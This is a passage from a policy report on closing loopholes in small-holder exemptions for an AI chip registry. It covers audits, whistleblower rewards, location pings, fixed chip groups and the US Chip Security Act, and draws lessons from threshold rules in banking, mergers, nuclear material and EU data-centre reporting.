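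A national regulator could write its own procedure but would still need a reason to choose one address over another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that inspections depend on other methods to identify suspicious sites, and that developers can weaken inspections by spreading training over many small clusters. It says supply-chain checks and whistleblowers should remain effective in that case. The IAEA, similarly, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work.

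Giving notice of an inspection is also risky, because a small user can move its chips quickly. Moving a large data centre takes months, but two people with a van could remove two servers in an afternoon. A regulator that gave an exempt user a week's warning might find the chips gone. The law could require users to keep purchase and transfer records for several years, so that they would at least have to explain any missing chips. If the chips are in a private home, a court should probably approve the visit first.

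Inspections are most useful after a tip or a mismatch in the sales data. Random inspections to look for fronts would be expensive and, if inspectors only counted chips, would achieve almost nothing.

### Whistleblowers

The people who set up several small holdings are the most likely to know that they belong together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists data-centre builders, maintenance staff, suppliers and employees in finance, procurement and legal departments among those who might know about undeclared chips. Large AI projects involve many people. The paper counts 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini.

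A project split among 100 fronts would need more people than a project in a single building, but most of them would know very little. Someone paid to act as director of one front would see only a small company that legally holds 16 H100s. Only the organisers, the engineers who connected the sites and perhaps an accountant would know about all the fronts. The paper warns that a determined organiser could keep secrets within a small, loyal group, and that AI could reduce the number of engineers a project needs. The second concern has grown now that AI agents can do much of the programming.

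Rewards can make people more willing to report what they know. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their information helps collect. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, it awarded about $600 million in 2023. The paper recommends paying only when investigators can independently confirm an allegation, to discourage false accusations against employers.

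A similar reward for reporting a front would depend heavily on whether the law counts each front's chips separately or adds them together. Suppose the fine equals the value of the chips, at $25,000 each. If the law treated each front as a separate offender, a whistleblower who exposed one would receive between $40,000 and $120,000. If it treated all 100 fronts as one cluster, the fine would be $40 million and the reward between $4 million and $12 million. An engineer would probably need the larger reward to risk a career by reporting.

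In April 2025, Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would have BIS reward people who report export-control violations. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. It would cover illegal exports, but not an American company that hides chips from a domestic registry. A registry law would need its own reward scheme and would need to protect employees who use it from being fired.

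### Privacy and the limits of official capacity

Checking an exemption means collecting information about people it was supposed to leave alone. Seller reports would give the government a list of nearly everyone who bought more than one H100-equivalent, even if those buyers never filled in a form. This weakens one of the main reasons for the exemption.

The registry can limit the intrusion on buyers by keeping sales records separate from its main files. Software could add up each buyer's purchases and show officials a name only if the total passed the threshold, an auditor selected the buyer or an investigator had a documented reason to ask. The registry could delete a sale once the chips were too old to matter. Checking all 10,000 users for shared addresses or payments is more intrusive because it means searching the records of people nobody suspects. A law could allow these checks but limit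 officials to a fixed list of facts and let them obtain bank statements only for users they had chosen to audit.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests publishing some details of the checks so that outsiders can test them, while keeping others confidential so that cheats can't prepare. For exempt users, the regulator could publish what an audit involves and what rights the user has, and keep the warning signs it looks for secret.

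Staff time may be the tighter limit. If each audit takes two officials three days, including travel and the report, 300 audits take 1,800 working days, or about eight officials for a year. The 1,500 audits needed for a 95 per cent chance with s = 0.2 would take about 41 officials. BIS has fewer than 600 employees for all its export-control work, and its enforcement of the chip controls is already in dispute. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren formally demanded information about the administration's alleged failure to enforce controls on AI chip exports to China (*Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026, a press release from the Senate Banking Committee's Democrats).

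With so few staff, a regulator would do best to start with sellers. If 50 distributors handled most sales, visiting each one once a year would take 300 working days at the same rate, less than two officials' time. Inspectors could then check the purchase records of thousands of exempt users without visiting any of them.

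## Chips that report their location or limit cluster size

Researchers have proposed two kinds of chip feature that could help officials check more exempt users. Location verification shows roughly where a chip is, so it could confirm that an exempt user's chips are still near the address in the registry. Fixed groups let a chip exchange data quickly only with the few chips that came with it, which would make small purchases hard to combine into a large cluster. Neither feature reveals who controls the chips.

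### How a chip can prove where it is

The most promising form of location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It works like this:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer stored in it, and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the reply took.
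4. The server converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The formula is

greatest distance = (reply time − signing time) × signal speed ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a reply takes 5 milliseconds and the chip needs at least 1 millisecond to sign, the chip is at most 400 km away. A cautious regulator would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, in case the owner had built a radio link. The limit would then be 600 km. The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays.

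A chip's owner can delay its reply but can't speed it up. Suppose someone moves a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen, 2,600 km away, and leaves a computer in Singapore to forward the messages. The detour adds about 26 milliseconds, so the reply arrives too late to show that the chip is within 400 km of Singapore. But the failed test doesn't show where the chip went, or even that it moved, because a congested network can cause the same delay.

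In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the US think tank IAPS considers delay-based checks much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to help enforce export controls. Their precision depends partly on where the servers are. A chip 300 km from the nearest server can't prove that it is any closer than that, and a 300 km circle around Hanoi includes part of southern China. Replies to several servers can narrow the area but won't normally identify a building.

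### What CSET found

In a 2026 report, CSET compared ways of locating exported chips. Tavenner interviews Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). Only physical inspections and delay-based checks, which CSET calls ping-based, met all four of its criteria: being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The other methods, including video inspections and GPS, fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

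The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. But Feldgoise says pings have "serious limitations". They can give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. CSET therefore recommends physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads.

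The cost comparison doesn't apply to exempt users, because CSET counted diverted chips, and a front company can keep its chips at the location listed in the registry.

Pings also depend on the chip's key staying secret. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* warns that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. A small computer at the registered address could then answer pings for a chip that had left the country. The paper proposes identifying chips by their physical characteristics instead.

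### What location reveals about an exempt user

Location verification can sometimes reveal that exempt chips have been brought together at one site. Suppose 200 front companies register chips in towns across the United States, and the organiser moves all the chips to a warehouse in Ohio. Chips registered in Seattle or Miami would then respond too slowly to the servers in those cities to pass the test. If hundreds of small holdings failed in the same month, officials would have a strong lead.

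The test works much less well in a small country. A building near Utrecht is within about 200 km of anywhere in the Netherlands. If each chip had to prove only that it was within 400 km of its registered address, chips registered in 200 different Dutch towns could all be kept in that building and still pass.

Chips could also send pings to each other. A reply within 10 microseconds would show that two chips were no more than 1 km apart by fibre. But a slow reply wouldn't prove that they were far apart, because an owner could hide a cluster by delaying the replies.

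Even a chip's precise location reveals little about who controls it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or be part of a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A developer could also place exempt chips in 200 towns and train a model across them over the internet, even if every chip reported its location accurately.

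### How fixed groups would work

Fixed groups address this problem by limiting what the chips can do together. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest encrypting the links between AI chips. This could let an owner prove how a cluster is connected, and regulators could also use it to limit the number of connected chips. A version for exempt users might go like this:

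1. The manufacturer assigns each chip to a group of, say, 16 and stores the identities of the other 15 in it.
2. When the machines start, the chips check each other's signatures and set up fast encrypted links.
3. The chips communicate with everything outside the group through a connection with a low speed limit.
4. If a chip fails, the manufacturer signs an instruction that admits a replacement and removes the old chip from the group.

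Suppose someone buys 3,200 H100s in lots of 16 and secretly puts them in one building. If they are ordinary chips, the owner can connect them with fast cables and train as efficiently as any other data centre. If they only work in fixed groups of 16, the owner has to use them as if they were at 200 separate sites. On Epoch AI's extrapolated estimate of the efficiency lost by splitting, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year would then need about 720 groups, or 11,520 chips, and the hardware would cost about $360 million instead of $100 million.

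### How slow the outside connection must be

Low-communication training makes fixed groups of chips less effective at limiting cluster size because little data has to pass between groups. Covenant-72B gives a rough idea of how slow a group's outside connection would have to be to prevent such training. At the assumed upload speed of 110 megabits per second, each participant could send at most about 1 GB in the 70 seconds between 20-minute stretches of training.

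A limit of 100 megabits per second would barely slow such a run. At 1 megabit per second, sending 1 GB would take more than two hours, and the chips would be idle almost 90 per cent of the time. The developer could reduce the idle time by training for longer between exchanges or compressing the updates further, probably with some loss of quality. So a limit this low would make joint training slow and expensive but would not rule it out.

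The low limit would also affect honest users. A group of 16 H100s answering questions in text could probably manage with 1 megabit per second, since text takes up little space. But the limit would also slow down saving a newly trained model, because it would have to cover the machine's own disks, which could pass the data on to another group. Saving a 10-billion-parameter model of about 20 GB once would take almost two days, compared with 27 minutes at 100 megabits per second. Laboratories save their models repeatedly during training in case something breaks, so many would find the low limit unworkable.

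Fixed groups therefore seem better suited to users who only run models than to laboratories that train them. They would still be somewhat useful at higher speeds, because they would force a hidden cluster to use the less efficient training methods.

### Readiness and other hardware limits

Fixed groups are much further from use than location checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* ranks enforcement built into hardware among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms it reviews. It estimates that these need 18 months to four years of research and development, then four years for the chips to become widespread enough. If work began in January 2027, fixed groups would become common sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

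The design also has to withstand tampering by owners, who have physical access to the machine and plenty of time. O'Gara and colleagues, who based their report on a workshop with hardware security researchers, say the protection might have to stop attackers as capable as governments. It would also have to work with the many ways developers connect their chips.

A meter on the chip could limit total use instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design in which small security circuits count down an allowance as the chip works. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and they would be the weakest option against a dishonest owner. An exempt user could use a secure meter to prove that it had stayed below a training threshold. But 200 front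 companies would have 200 allowances, so a meter alone wouldn't expose a training run split among them.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act is the main attempt to require such features by law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text in March 2026, by 42 votes to none according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The bill would require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. As Rehman quotes it, this requirement sets no minimum order, so it would apply to a foreign laboratory buying eight chips as well as to a cloud company buying 8,000.

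The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and could rely on inspections alone, so chips might never report their location even if the bill became law. The bill describes the inspections as "periodic", which Rehman criticises because owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand.

The bill would give the department up to a year to introduce the first mechanisms, up from 180 days in the original May 2025 version. A year seems realistic for the simpler methods. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists possible checks that could be in place in about that time. More advanced mechanisms could take four years, because the department would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them.

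One optional provision would let the department keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, which would be close to a chip registry. Rehman wants this record to be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty.

The government's costs would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Companies that make, sell or transfer advanced chips would have to give BIS information on request even if they didn't need a licence, but the budget office expects them to have this information already.

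The bill seems unlikely to lead to fixed groups of chips. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill doesn't require features that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A limit on connections between chips would also hinder their capability.

On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. According to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026), some of the bill's language comes from the Chip Security Act. The House had not yet voted on the bill, and its details may differ from the March text.

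### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), chipmakers' main trade body, opposed the Act shortly before the committee vote. It objected to blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that they could undermine trust in American chips (SIA 2026). In a joint letter, CCIA and other technology trade associations, including the SIA, urged lawmakers to evaluate the proposals with experts from industry and NIST, the US standards agency, before requiring anything.

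Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the Act and has designed computer chips, says Nvidia was more positive in private. According to Newsroom America, Foster recalled that the company's representatives answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm the account.

Other evidence suggests that Foster is right about location checks. Independent experts interviewed for Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* agreed with Foster's 2025 claim that Nvidia's chips contained much of the necessary technology. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. Nvidia has also begun to require location checks from foreign cloud providers.

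The trade groups have a stronger case on security. A demonstration with a cooperative owner shows that a chip can answer a ping, but not that the system would withstand someone trying to extract the key. The trade groups' objection is also stronger against fixed groups, because nobody appears to have demonstrated them on a commercial AI chip.

The industry is divided too. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter from six companies that back the Act. They expect more reliable checks to bring faster export approvals and larger sales.

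### Chips already sold

Location checks could cover many existing chips. IAPS found that a software-only version seemed feasible and relatively cheap. But owners would have to install the software and connect the machine to the internet, and someone hiding chips would do neither. A registry could require a successful check when an owner first declares old chips and again whenever the chips change hands. The March text of the Chip Security Act also seems to cover old chips resold within a foreign country. The new owner might be able to meet the requirement through inspections if the chips couldn't respond to a ping.

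Manufacturers can't add secure fixed groups to chips they have already sold, because the protection has to be part of the hardware. If 5 per cent of chips fail each year, about three-quarters of the 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025 will still work at the end of 2030. A hidden cluster of 3,200 H100s would use only one five-thousandth of the original stock. So for years, anyone who wanted to avoid the limits could buy older chips and still complete a training run above a fixed threshold.

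### Privacy for small owners

The Center for AI Safety argues that ping-based checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. Locating a chip to within an area several hundred kilometres wide reveals little about a person. But the server also receives the chip's internet address, which can often identify the town and, with the internet provider's records, the household. Frequent pings would also show when a machine was on and when it moved.

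A registry could avoid most of this by checking small owners' chips every three months. The manufacturer could run the servers, delete the internet addresses and tell the registry only whether each chip had passed. Officials would need another reason to ask for more information. Some hospitals keep their machines off the internet to protect patients' data, so they would need an alternative, such as an occasional visit.

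### Making the exemption conditional

A regulator could exempt only users whose chips have these features, but that would exclude laboratories that buy second-hand servers because they can't afford new ones. A fairer rule would keep a basic exemption for any chips and offer a higher threshold to users who accept hardware limits.

Suppose the basic limit is 16 H100s, and owners whose chips come in fixed groups of 16 can have up to 64. Someone planning a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year would need 720 groups, split among 180 front companies with four groups each. With ordinary chips and the basic limit, the organiser would need 200 front companies if the chips were gathered in one building. The higher limit could therefore let honest users have four times as many chips without making such a cluster much easier to hide.

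The trade-off is worse if the organiser leaves the chips in separate places. Ordinary chips under the basic limit would then lose the same efficiency, so the project would need 720 front companies instead of 180. The calculation also assumes that the outside connections are as slow as ordinary internet links and that nobody breaks the protection. A regulator should therefore start with a smaller increase, perhaps to 32.

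Location verification alone doesn't justify a higher limit, because front companies can pass every test. It could replace some paperwork, such as photographs of serial numbers, but officials would have to allow for ordinary breakdowns. If 10,000 exempt users had eight chips each and 5 per cent of the chips failed every year, about eleven chips a day would break and stop responding. An owner should have a few weeks to repair or replace a chip that stops responding before losing the exemption.

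## How size exemptions have worked in other fields

No country has run a chip registry with a size exemption, so evidence about how people respond to one must come from other fields. Banks, merger authorities, nuclear regulators and European energy officials all exempt small cases from some reporting duty. Chips differ from what those bodies deal with because they last for years, can be used from another country, lose value quickly, and are made by only a few firms.

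### Cash transactions above $10,000

US banks, casinos and money-transfer businesses must file a report when someone pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in a day. They filed about 167 million of these reports in the ten years to 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

The law deals with splitting in two ways. Since 1987, a bank has had to add together all the cash transactions that it knows one person made, or had others make, in one business day. Three deposits of $4,000 at three branches therefore lead to a report. Structuring transactions to avoid a report is also a federal crime. A customer who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday stays below the daily reporting threshold but commits a crime if the aim was to avoid a report. A bank that suspects this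 must file a separate suspicious activity report.

Banks and other firms reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in each year from 2019 to 2023. Some of these probably involved honest people avoiding paperwork, since bank staff told GAO that customers sometimes cancel or break up a transaction when they hear what information they must give. The threshold leads to a lot of apparent splitting, but the figure doesn't measure how much the banks miss. Most of the law enforcement agencies that GAO interviewed said criminals know about the threshold and change their behaviour to avoid it, and many said this makes them easier to catch in other ways.

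Over the ten years, law enforcement agencies accessed only about 5.4 per cent of the reports through the main government portal. GAO recommended reducing the number of unused reports, for example by raising the threshold. Yet an estimated 91 per cent of agencies called the reports important to their investigations or prosecutions. The reports can be important even though few are opened, because investigators mostly search them for the names of people they already suspect, and nobody knows in advance which names will come up. In a chip registry, by contrast, software that adds up each buyer's purchases would use every sale record, including those no official opens, so a low share of opened records would be a poor reason to stop collecting them.

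The $10,000 cash reporting limit dates from 1972 and has never been adjusted for inflation. With adjustment, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and the number of reports would have been at least 90 per cent lower in every year since 2014. Instead, the number grew from 12.9 million in 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023, and ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025) gives 20.5 million for 2024. A fixed registration threshold in TPP would also become stricter over time, but much faster. Inflation took 51 years to shrink the real value of the cash limit by a factor of about seven. If chips keep getting faster by a factor of 1.38 a year, a fixed TPP threshold will shrink by the same factor relative to chip performance in about six years.

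Banks can exempt trusted customers from the reports, but large and regional banks told GAO that they rarely do so. Exempting a company listed on a major stock exchange is fairly simple, but only about 6,000 companies are listed, while the 2023 reports named nearly 11 million business customers. For most other businesses, the bank must check that no more than half of the revenue comes from activities such as gambling, money transfers or car sales, and must review the exemption every year. The government estimates that filing a report costs about $3.40, while several banks and credit unions put the cost between $10 and $81. Many bankers found it cheaper and less risky to keep filing. A chip registry that gave trusted laboratories a special status could easily have the same problem, because if the annual form is short, few laboratories will go through a longer procedure to avoid it.

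The one-day window would not work well for chips. A rule that exempted purchases of up to 16 chips a day would let someone buy 5,840 in a year, and all of them would still be usable at the end of the year. A bank also adds up only the transactions it knows about, so a customer who uses several banks may avoid a report. A registry that kept a running total for each buyer across all sellers wouldn't have this gap.

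Aggregation can also make records harder to use. Officials told GAO that some large combined reports mix unrelated people, and one bank described reports with more than 750 parties. If a university registers as a single holder, its entry should still list each laboratory's chips separately.

### Mergers too small to notify

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the antitrust authorities and wait before completing it. Smaller mergers are exempt from notification, though they can still be illegal. *Stealth Mergers* (2024) explains that if small deals rarely threaten competition, exempting them saves cost and delay.

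In 2001, Congress abruptly raised the main threshold for merger notification to $50 million, from between $10 million and $15 million depending on the test. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, compares two groups of mergers before and after this change to find out what notification had been preventing. One group is the newly exempt deals, worth between $15 million and $50 million, and the other is deals above $50 million, which still required notification (Truth on the Market, *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, 2019). A recession or a stock-market boom would probably affect both groups, so if only the newly exempt group changes, the likely cause is the new threshold.

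Investigations of newly exempt mergers fell to almost zero, and the number of such mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to the weaker scrutiny. A summary by the American Economic Association adds that notifications and investigations fell immediately. So the authorities did not replace the missing notifications with information from other sources.

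Truth on the Market objects that the effects on competition remain unknown. The study counts mergers and investigations, and a merger between competitors doesn't necessarily raise prices. The objection matters a great deal for antitrust policy but much less for a chip registry, where the worry is that people will change their behavior once officials stop looking. The study's evidence on that point is strong, and it is the only evidence from the five fields that compares an exempt group with a similar group that had to keep reporting.

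To prevent buyers from splitting deals, the merger rules generally count everything a buyer already holds in the same target company and disregard steps taken only to avoid notification. But they don't add together purchases of separate companies from separate owners. A chain could buy 30 clinics from 30 owners without notifying anyone, provided that each deal was below the threshold, which is now $134 million. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* examines this problem in the US dialysis industry and argues that seemingly insignificant mergers can do substantial harm in industries divided into many separate markets.

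Someone who buys old servers from 200 laboratories is acting much like a chain that buys up small clinics, since each purchase looks harmless on its own. But chips are easier to regulate by size than clinic mergers are. Two small clinics can be the only ones in a town, so the price of a clinic is a poor guide to the harm a merger could do. A training run depends on the total amount of computation, which can be estimated fairly well from the number and speed of the chips.

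Even when a merger is exempt from reporting, customers and rivals can see that the business has a new owner, and they can complain. A hidden cluster has no customers or rivals to notice it. Officials can also sometimes reverse a merger in court, but they can't undo a training run once copies of the model have spread. These differences suggest that exempting chips from reporting is riskier than exempting mergers of comparable importance.

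### Small radioactive sources

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets anyone hold very small amounts of radioactive material without a licence. The rule, in eCFR's *Exempt quantities*, limits the size of each quantity but not how many a person may own. It forbids combining quantities to exceed that limit "for purposes of producing an increased radiation level".

Under the NRC's *Conditions of licenses* (1970), sellers may supply at most ten exempt quantities of radioactive material in one transaction, and they must pack each separately and warn buyers not to combine them. One exempt quantity can contain different materials if the fractions of their individual limits add up to no more than one. The limit is 100 microcuries for carbon-14 and 1,000 for hydrogen-3, so 50 microcuries of carbon-14 and 500 of hydrogen-3 make exactly one exempt quantity. Converting a mixed holding of chips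 into H100-equivalents works the same way.

A ban on combining exempt items would work poorly for chips. Someone who combines radioactive sources has to bring them together in one place, but the owner of 200 exempt servers can link them over the internet and disconnect them before an inspector arrives. A limit of ten items per transaction wouldn't help much either, because the buyer could place another order the next day.

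The NRC's experience with sellers' reports is discouraging. Companies that distribute exempt products have to report their transfers every year, but NRC (2026) says that the agency has not received complete or timely information since 2013 and has seldom used what it got. In May 2026 it proposed ending the annual reports and asking sellers for their records when it needs them. That might be enough for the NRC, which wanted the figures mainly to estimate the public's exposure to radiation and already has decades of data, but the operators of a chip registry would need to learn of each sale soon after it happens to notice that a buyer has passed the threshold. The case also suggests that sellers report carelessly when nobody uses the reports.

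Larger radioactive sources require a licence. Regulators sort them into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. A national system tracks each category 1 and 2 source from manufacture to disposal. Category 3 sources can still cause permanent injury, but the system doesn't track them, and their sellers don't have to check a buyer's licence with the authorities. Category 3 is therefore a good example of what happens just below a threshold, and GAO has tested it undercover.

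For GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators set up three fictitious companies in empty rented premises. Each applied for a licence for a radioactive source slightly below category 2. Officials visited all three and rejected two of the applications. In the third case, the official accepted the company's assurances, and GAO then got sellers to commit to supplying several category 3 quantities that together amounted to category 2.

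In GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators used shell companies and forged licences to order category 3 radioactive material from two US sellers. Both sellers shipped it, and GAO sent it back. An attempt to buy from abroad failed because the seller asked a state regulator about the licence, which US rules didn't require. That seems to be the third order mentioned in NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, which failed when the licence turned out to be fraudulent.

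These samples are tiny. The 2016 visits exposed two of the three front companies, but GAO had not tried to make the premises look like a working business. A front for a chip buyer would have real servers, so chip auditors would probably catch a smaller share. The tests show more clearly where the checks failed. Each seller who shipped the material saw one plausible order, and no system added the orders together.

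Fixing this has proved difficult. In 2009, the NRC's commissioners split two to two on adding category 3 to the tracking system. GAO recommended in 2016 that sellers check these licences with the regulator. NRC staff eventually drafted a rule, but the commissioners were "unable to reach a decision" and the NRC dropped it (Federal Register, 2024). GAO found no further action by March 2026.

The dispute is partly over which harm the threshold should prevent. The NRC considers deaths and injuries from radiation, which a category 3 source is unlikely to cause on a large scale. GAO also counts evacuation and clean-up. It cites a 2019 accident at the University of Washington that involved less than a category 3 quantity and cost $156 million. A chip regulator will face the same dispute if it bases its threshold on training runs and the first serious harm comes from someone running an existing model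 on a few chips.

Seller checks should be easier for chips than for radioactive material. NRC officials told GAO that their licences are too complex for fully automatic checks, whereas a chip registry would only have to compare a buyer's total with the threshold. But while a radioactive source weakens at a known rate until it is no longer dangerous, a chip keeps its speed as its price falls. Dangerous quantities therefore become affordable to more people, often through second-hand dealers who have no dealings with the manufacturer.

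### Nuclear material and small quantities protocols

The IAEA uses inspections and accounts, known as safeguards, to check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. A country can ask the agency to exempt small amounts, but the model agreement, IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), limits the total exempted nationwide. For plutonium and enriched uranium, the limit is one kilogram. Less enriched uranium counts for less, so 125 kg at 4 per cent enrichment, typical of reactor fuel, counts as one kilogram.

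All the exempt plutonium in a country could total no more than 1 kg, an eighth of the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. Splitting the material among many users doesn't get around the cap, because it applies to their combined total. A regulator therefore wouldn't need to know which users were working together.

A cap on exempt chips as strict as the IAEA's would be unworkable. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year takes about 3,200 H100s. An eighth of that is 400, enough for 25 exempt users with 16 chips each, and a large country has far more small laboratories than that. A looser cap could still be useful as a warning. If the exempt total reached it, the registry could make new buyers register, however small they were, without refusing them chips. A cap on exempt chips would not limit people who rent computing power over the internet, a problem the IAEA does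 not have with plutonium.

Countries with little or no nuclear material can get a much broader exemption, called a small quantities protocol. The original 1974 text suspended most reporting rules and all inspection rules. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia (2022), in *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols*, point out that the IAEA therefore couldn't verify that a country qualified. It had to grant the protocol unless it already had information that cast doubt on the country's claim. According to the Arms Control Association, a country with the protocol could also build a nuclear facility without telling the IAEA until six months before bringing in nuclear material.

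By 2005, 76 countries had small quantities protocols in force. The IAEA's director general gave its board a choice between phasing them out and tightening them, and the board chose to tighten them. *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (IAEA, 2006) sets out the changes. A country with a nuclear facility, or a plan for one, no longer qualifies. Every country with a protocol has to give the agency an initial report of its nuclear material, and inspectors can visit.

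The new text applies only to countries that agree to it, and some took a very long time to do so. In 2024, the IAEA reached conclusions about 175 of the 190 countries where it applied safeguards. The other 15 all still had the 1974 text, and the agency had too little information to tell whether they were hiding anything. A later IAEA report records that Cyprus, Mongolia, Oman, Zambia and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines amended their texts in the year to June 2025.

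An automatic exemption for chip owners would have the same flaw as the 1974 text of the IAEA's small quantities protocol, which waived both the initial declaration and the right to inspect. The 2005 reform kept the exemption but restored these two requirements, which would be a very light burden on a small laboratory. A mistake in a national registry's rules would be easier to correct than one in the IAEA's, because a new law applies to every owner at once. An international chip agreement would not have that advantage, so its exemptions should expire unless governments renew them.

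### Data centres in the European Union

The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centre owners and operators to report their energy use every year if their installed computing equipment can draw 500 kW or more. Data centres used only for defence or civil protection are exempt. Sixteen H100s and their servers draw about 20 kW, so a site would reach the threshold with roughly 400 H100s. Four GB200 racks would probably stay just below it, although together they are as fast as about 728 H100s.

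The directive counts equipment by site, regardless of who owns it, which would also suit chips in buildings with many tenants. But it doesn't add up equipment across sites, so a company with ten data centres of 490 kW each would have 4.9 MW of equipment and nothing to report. This hardly matters for a survey of energy use, because few companies would split their equipment between ten small sites just to avoid reporting. Someone hiding a cluster might, and low-communication training would let them train a model across the sites.

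Operators had to file their first reports in September 2024, and reporting in that round was far from complete. The requirement covered large, fixed buildings with electricity contracts, so compliance with a registry of much smaller chip holdings will probably be worse at first unless sellers do most of the reporting.

### Which features limited abuse

The table compares the five cases. The evidence in the last column ranges from a controlled comparison for mergers to a few undercover tests for radioactive sources.

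| Case | Threshold | Rule against splitting | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash reports | $10,000 a day | Each bank adds up the day's transactions, and structuring is a crime | More than 900,000 suspected cases of structuring a year |
| Mergers | $50 million from 2001 | Holdings in the same target count together | Investigations of newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply |
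| Radioactive sources | A limit for each material, with national tracking from category 2 | Nobody may combine exempt quantities above the limit | GAO's front companies got one licence out of three in 2016 and material from two sellers in 2022 |
| Nuclear material | 1 kg of plutonium or the equivalent | The limit applies to a country's total | The IAEA could reach no conclusion on 15 countries with the old protocol in 2024 |
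| EU data centres | 500 kW a site | None across sites | Incomplete reporting in the first round |

Aggregation rules worked only where someone could see all the transactions to be added up. A bank can add up deposits at its own branches but not those at other banks. The merger rules miss a buyer who takes over many separate companies, and in GAO's tests each seller knew about only one order. Closing these gaps required a single record of all the transactions, not better definitions. A chip registry would provide that record if every seller reported to it.

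Seller checks have the most direct evidence, although it comes from very few cases. The sellers who accepted a copy of a licence shipped the material, and the one who called the regulator stopped the purchase. Such a check takes minutes and happens before the buyer receives the goods. But it only confirms what the registry records, and a front company can have a valid exemption number, just as GAO's third company in 2016 obtained a genuine licence from an official who had visited it.

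Penalties for structuring probably deter some people, but nobody has measured how many. More clearly, they give banks a reason to look for split transactions and report them. A similar offence for chips would work best if sellers had to report suspicious orders, such as several new companies paying from the same account. Without that duty, prosecutors would have to prove a buyer's purpose with little evidence. The ban on combining radioactive sources has this weakness because it relies on owners to obey a label.

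Of these features, only a cap on the exempt total works if nobody knows who controls whom. It limits the damage that hidden links between exempt users can do. But officials have to know how much exempt users hold, and an exemption can easily leave them without that information, as the 1974 protocols show. For chips, the cap therefore depends on seller reports as much as aggregation does.
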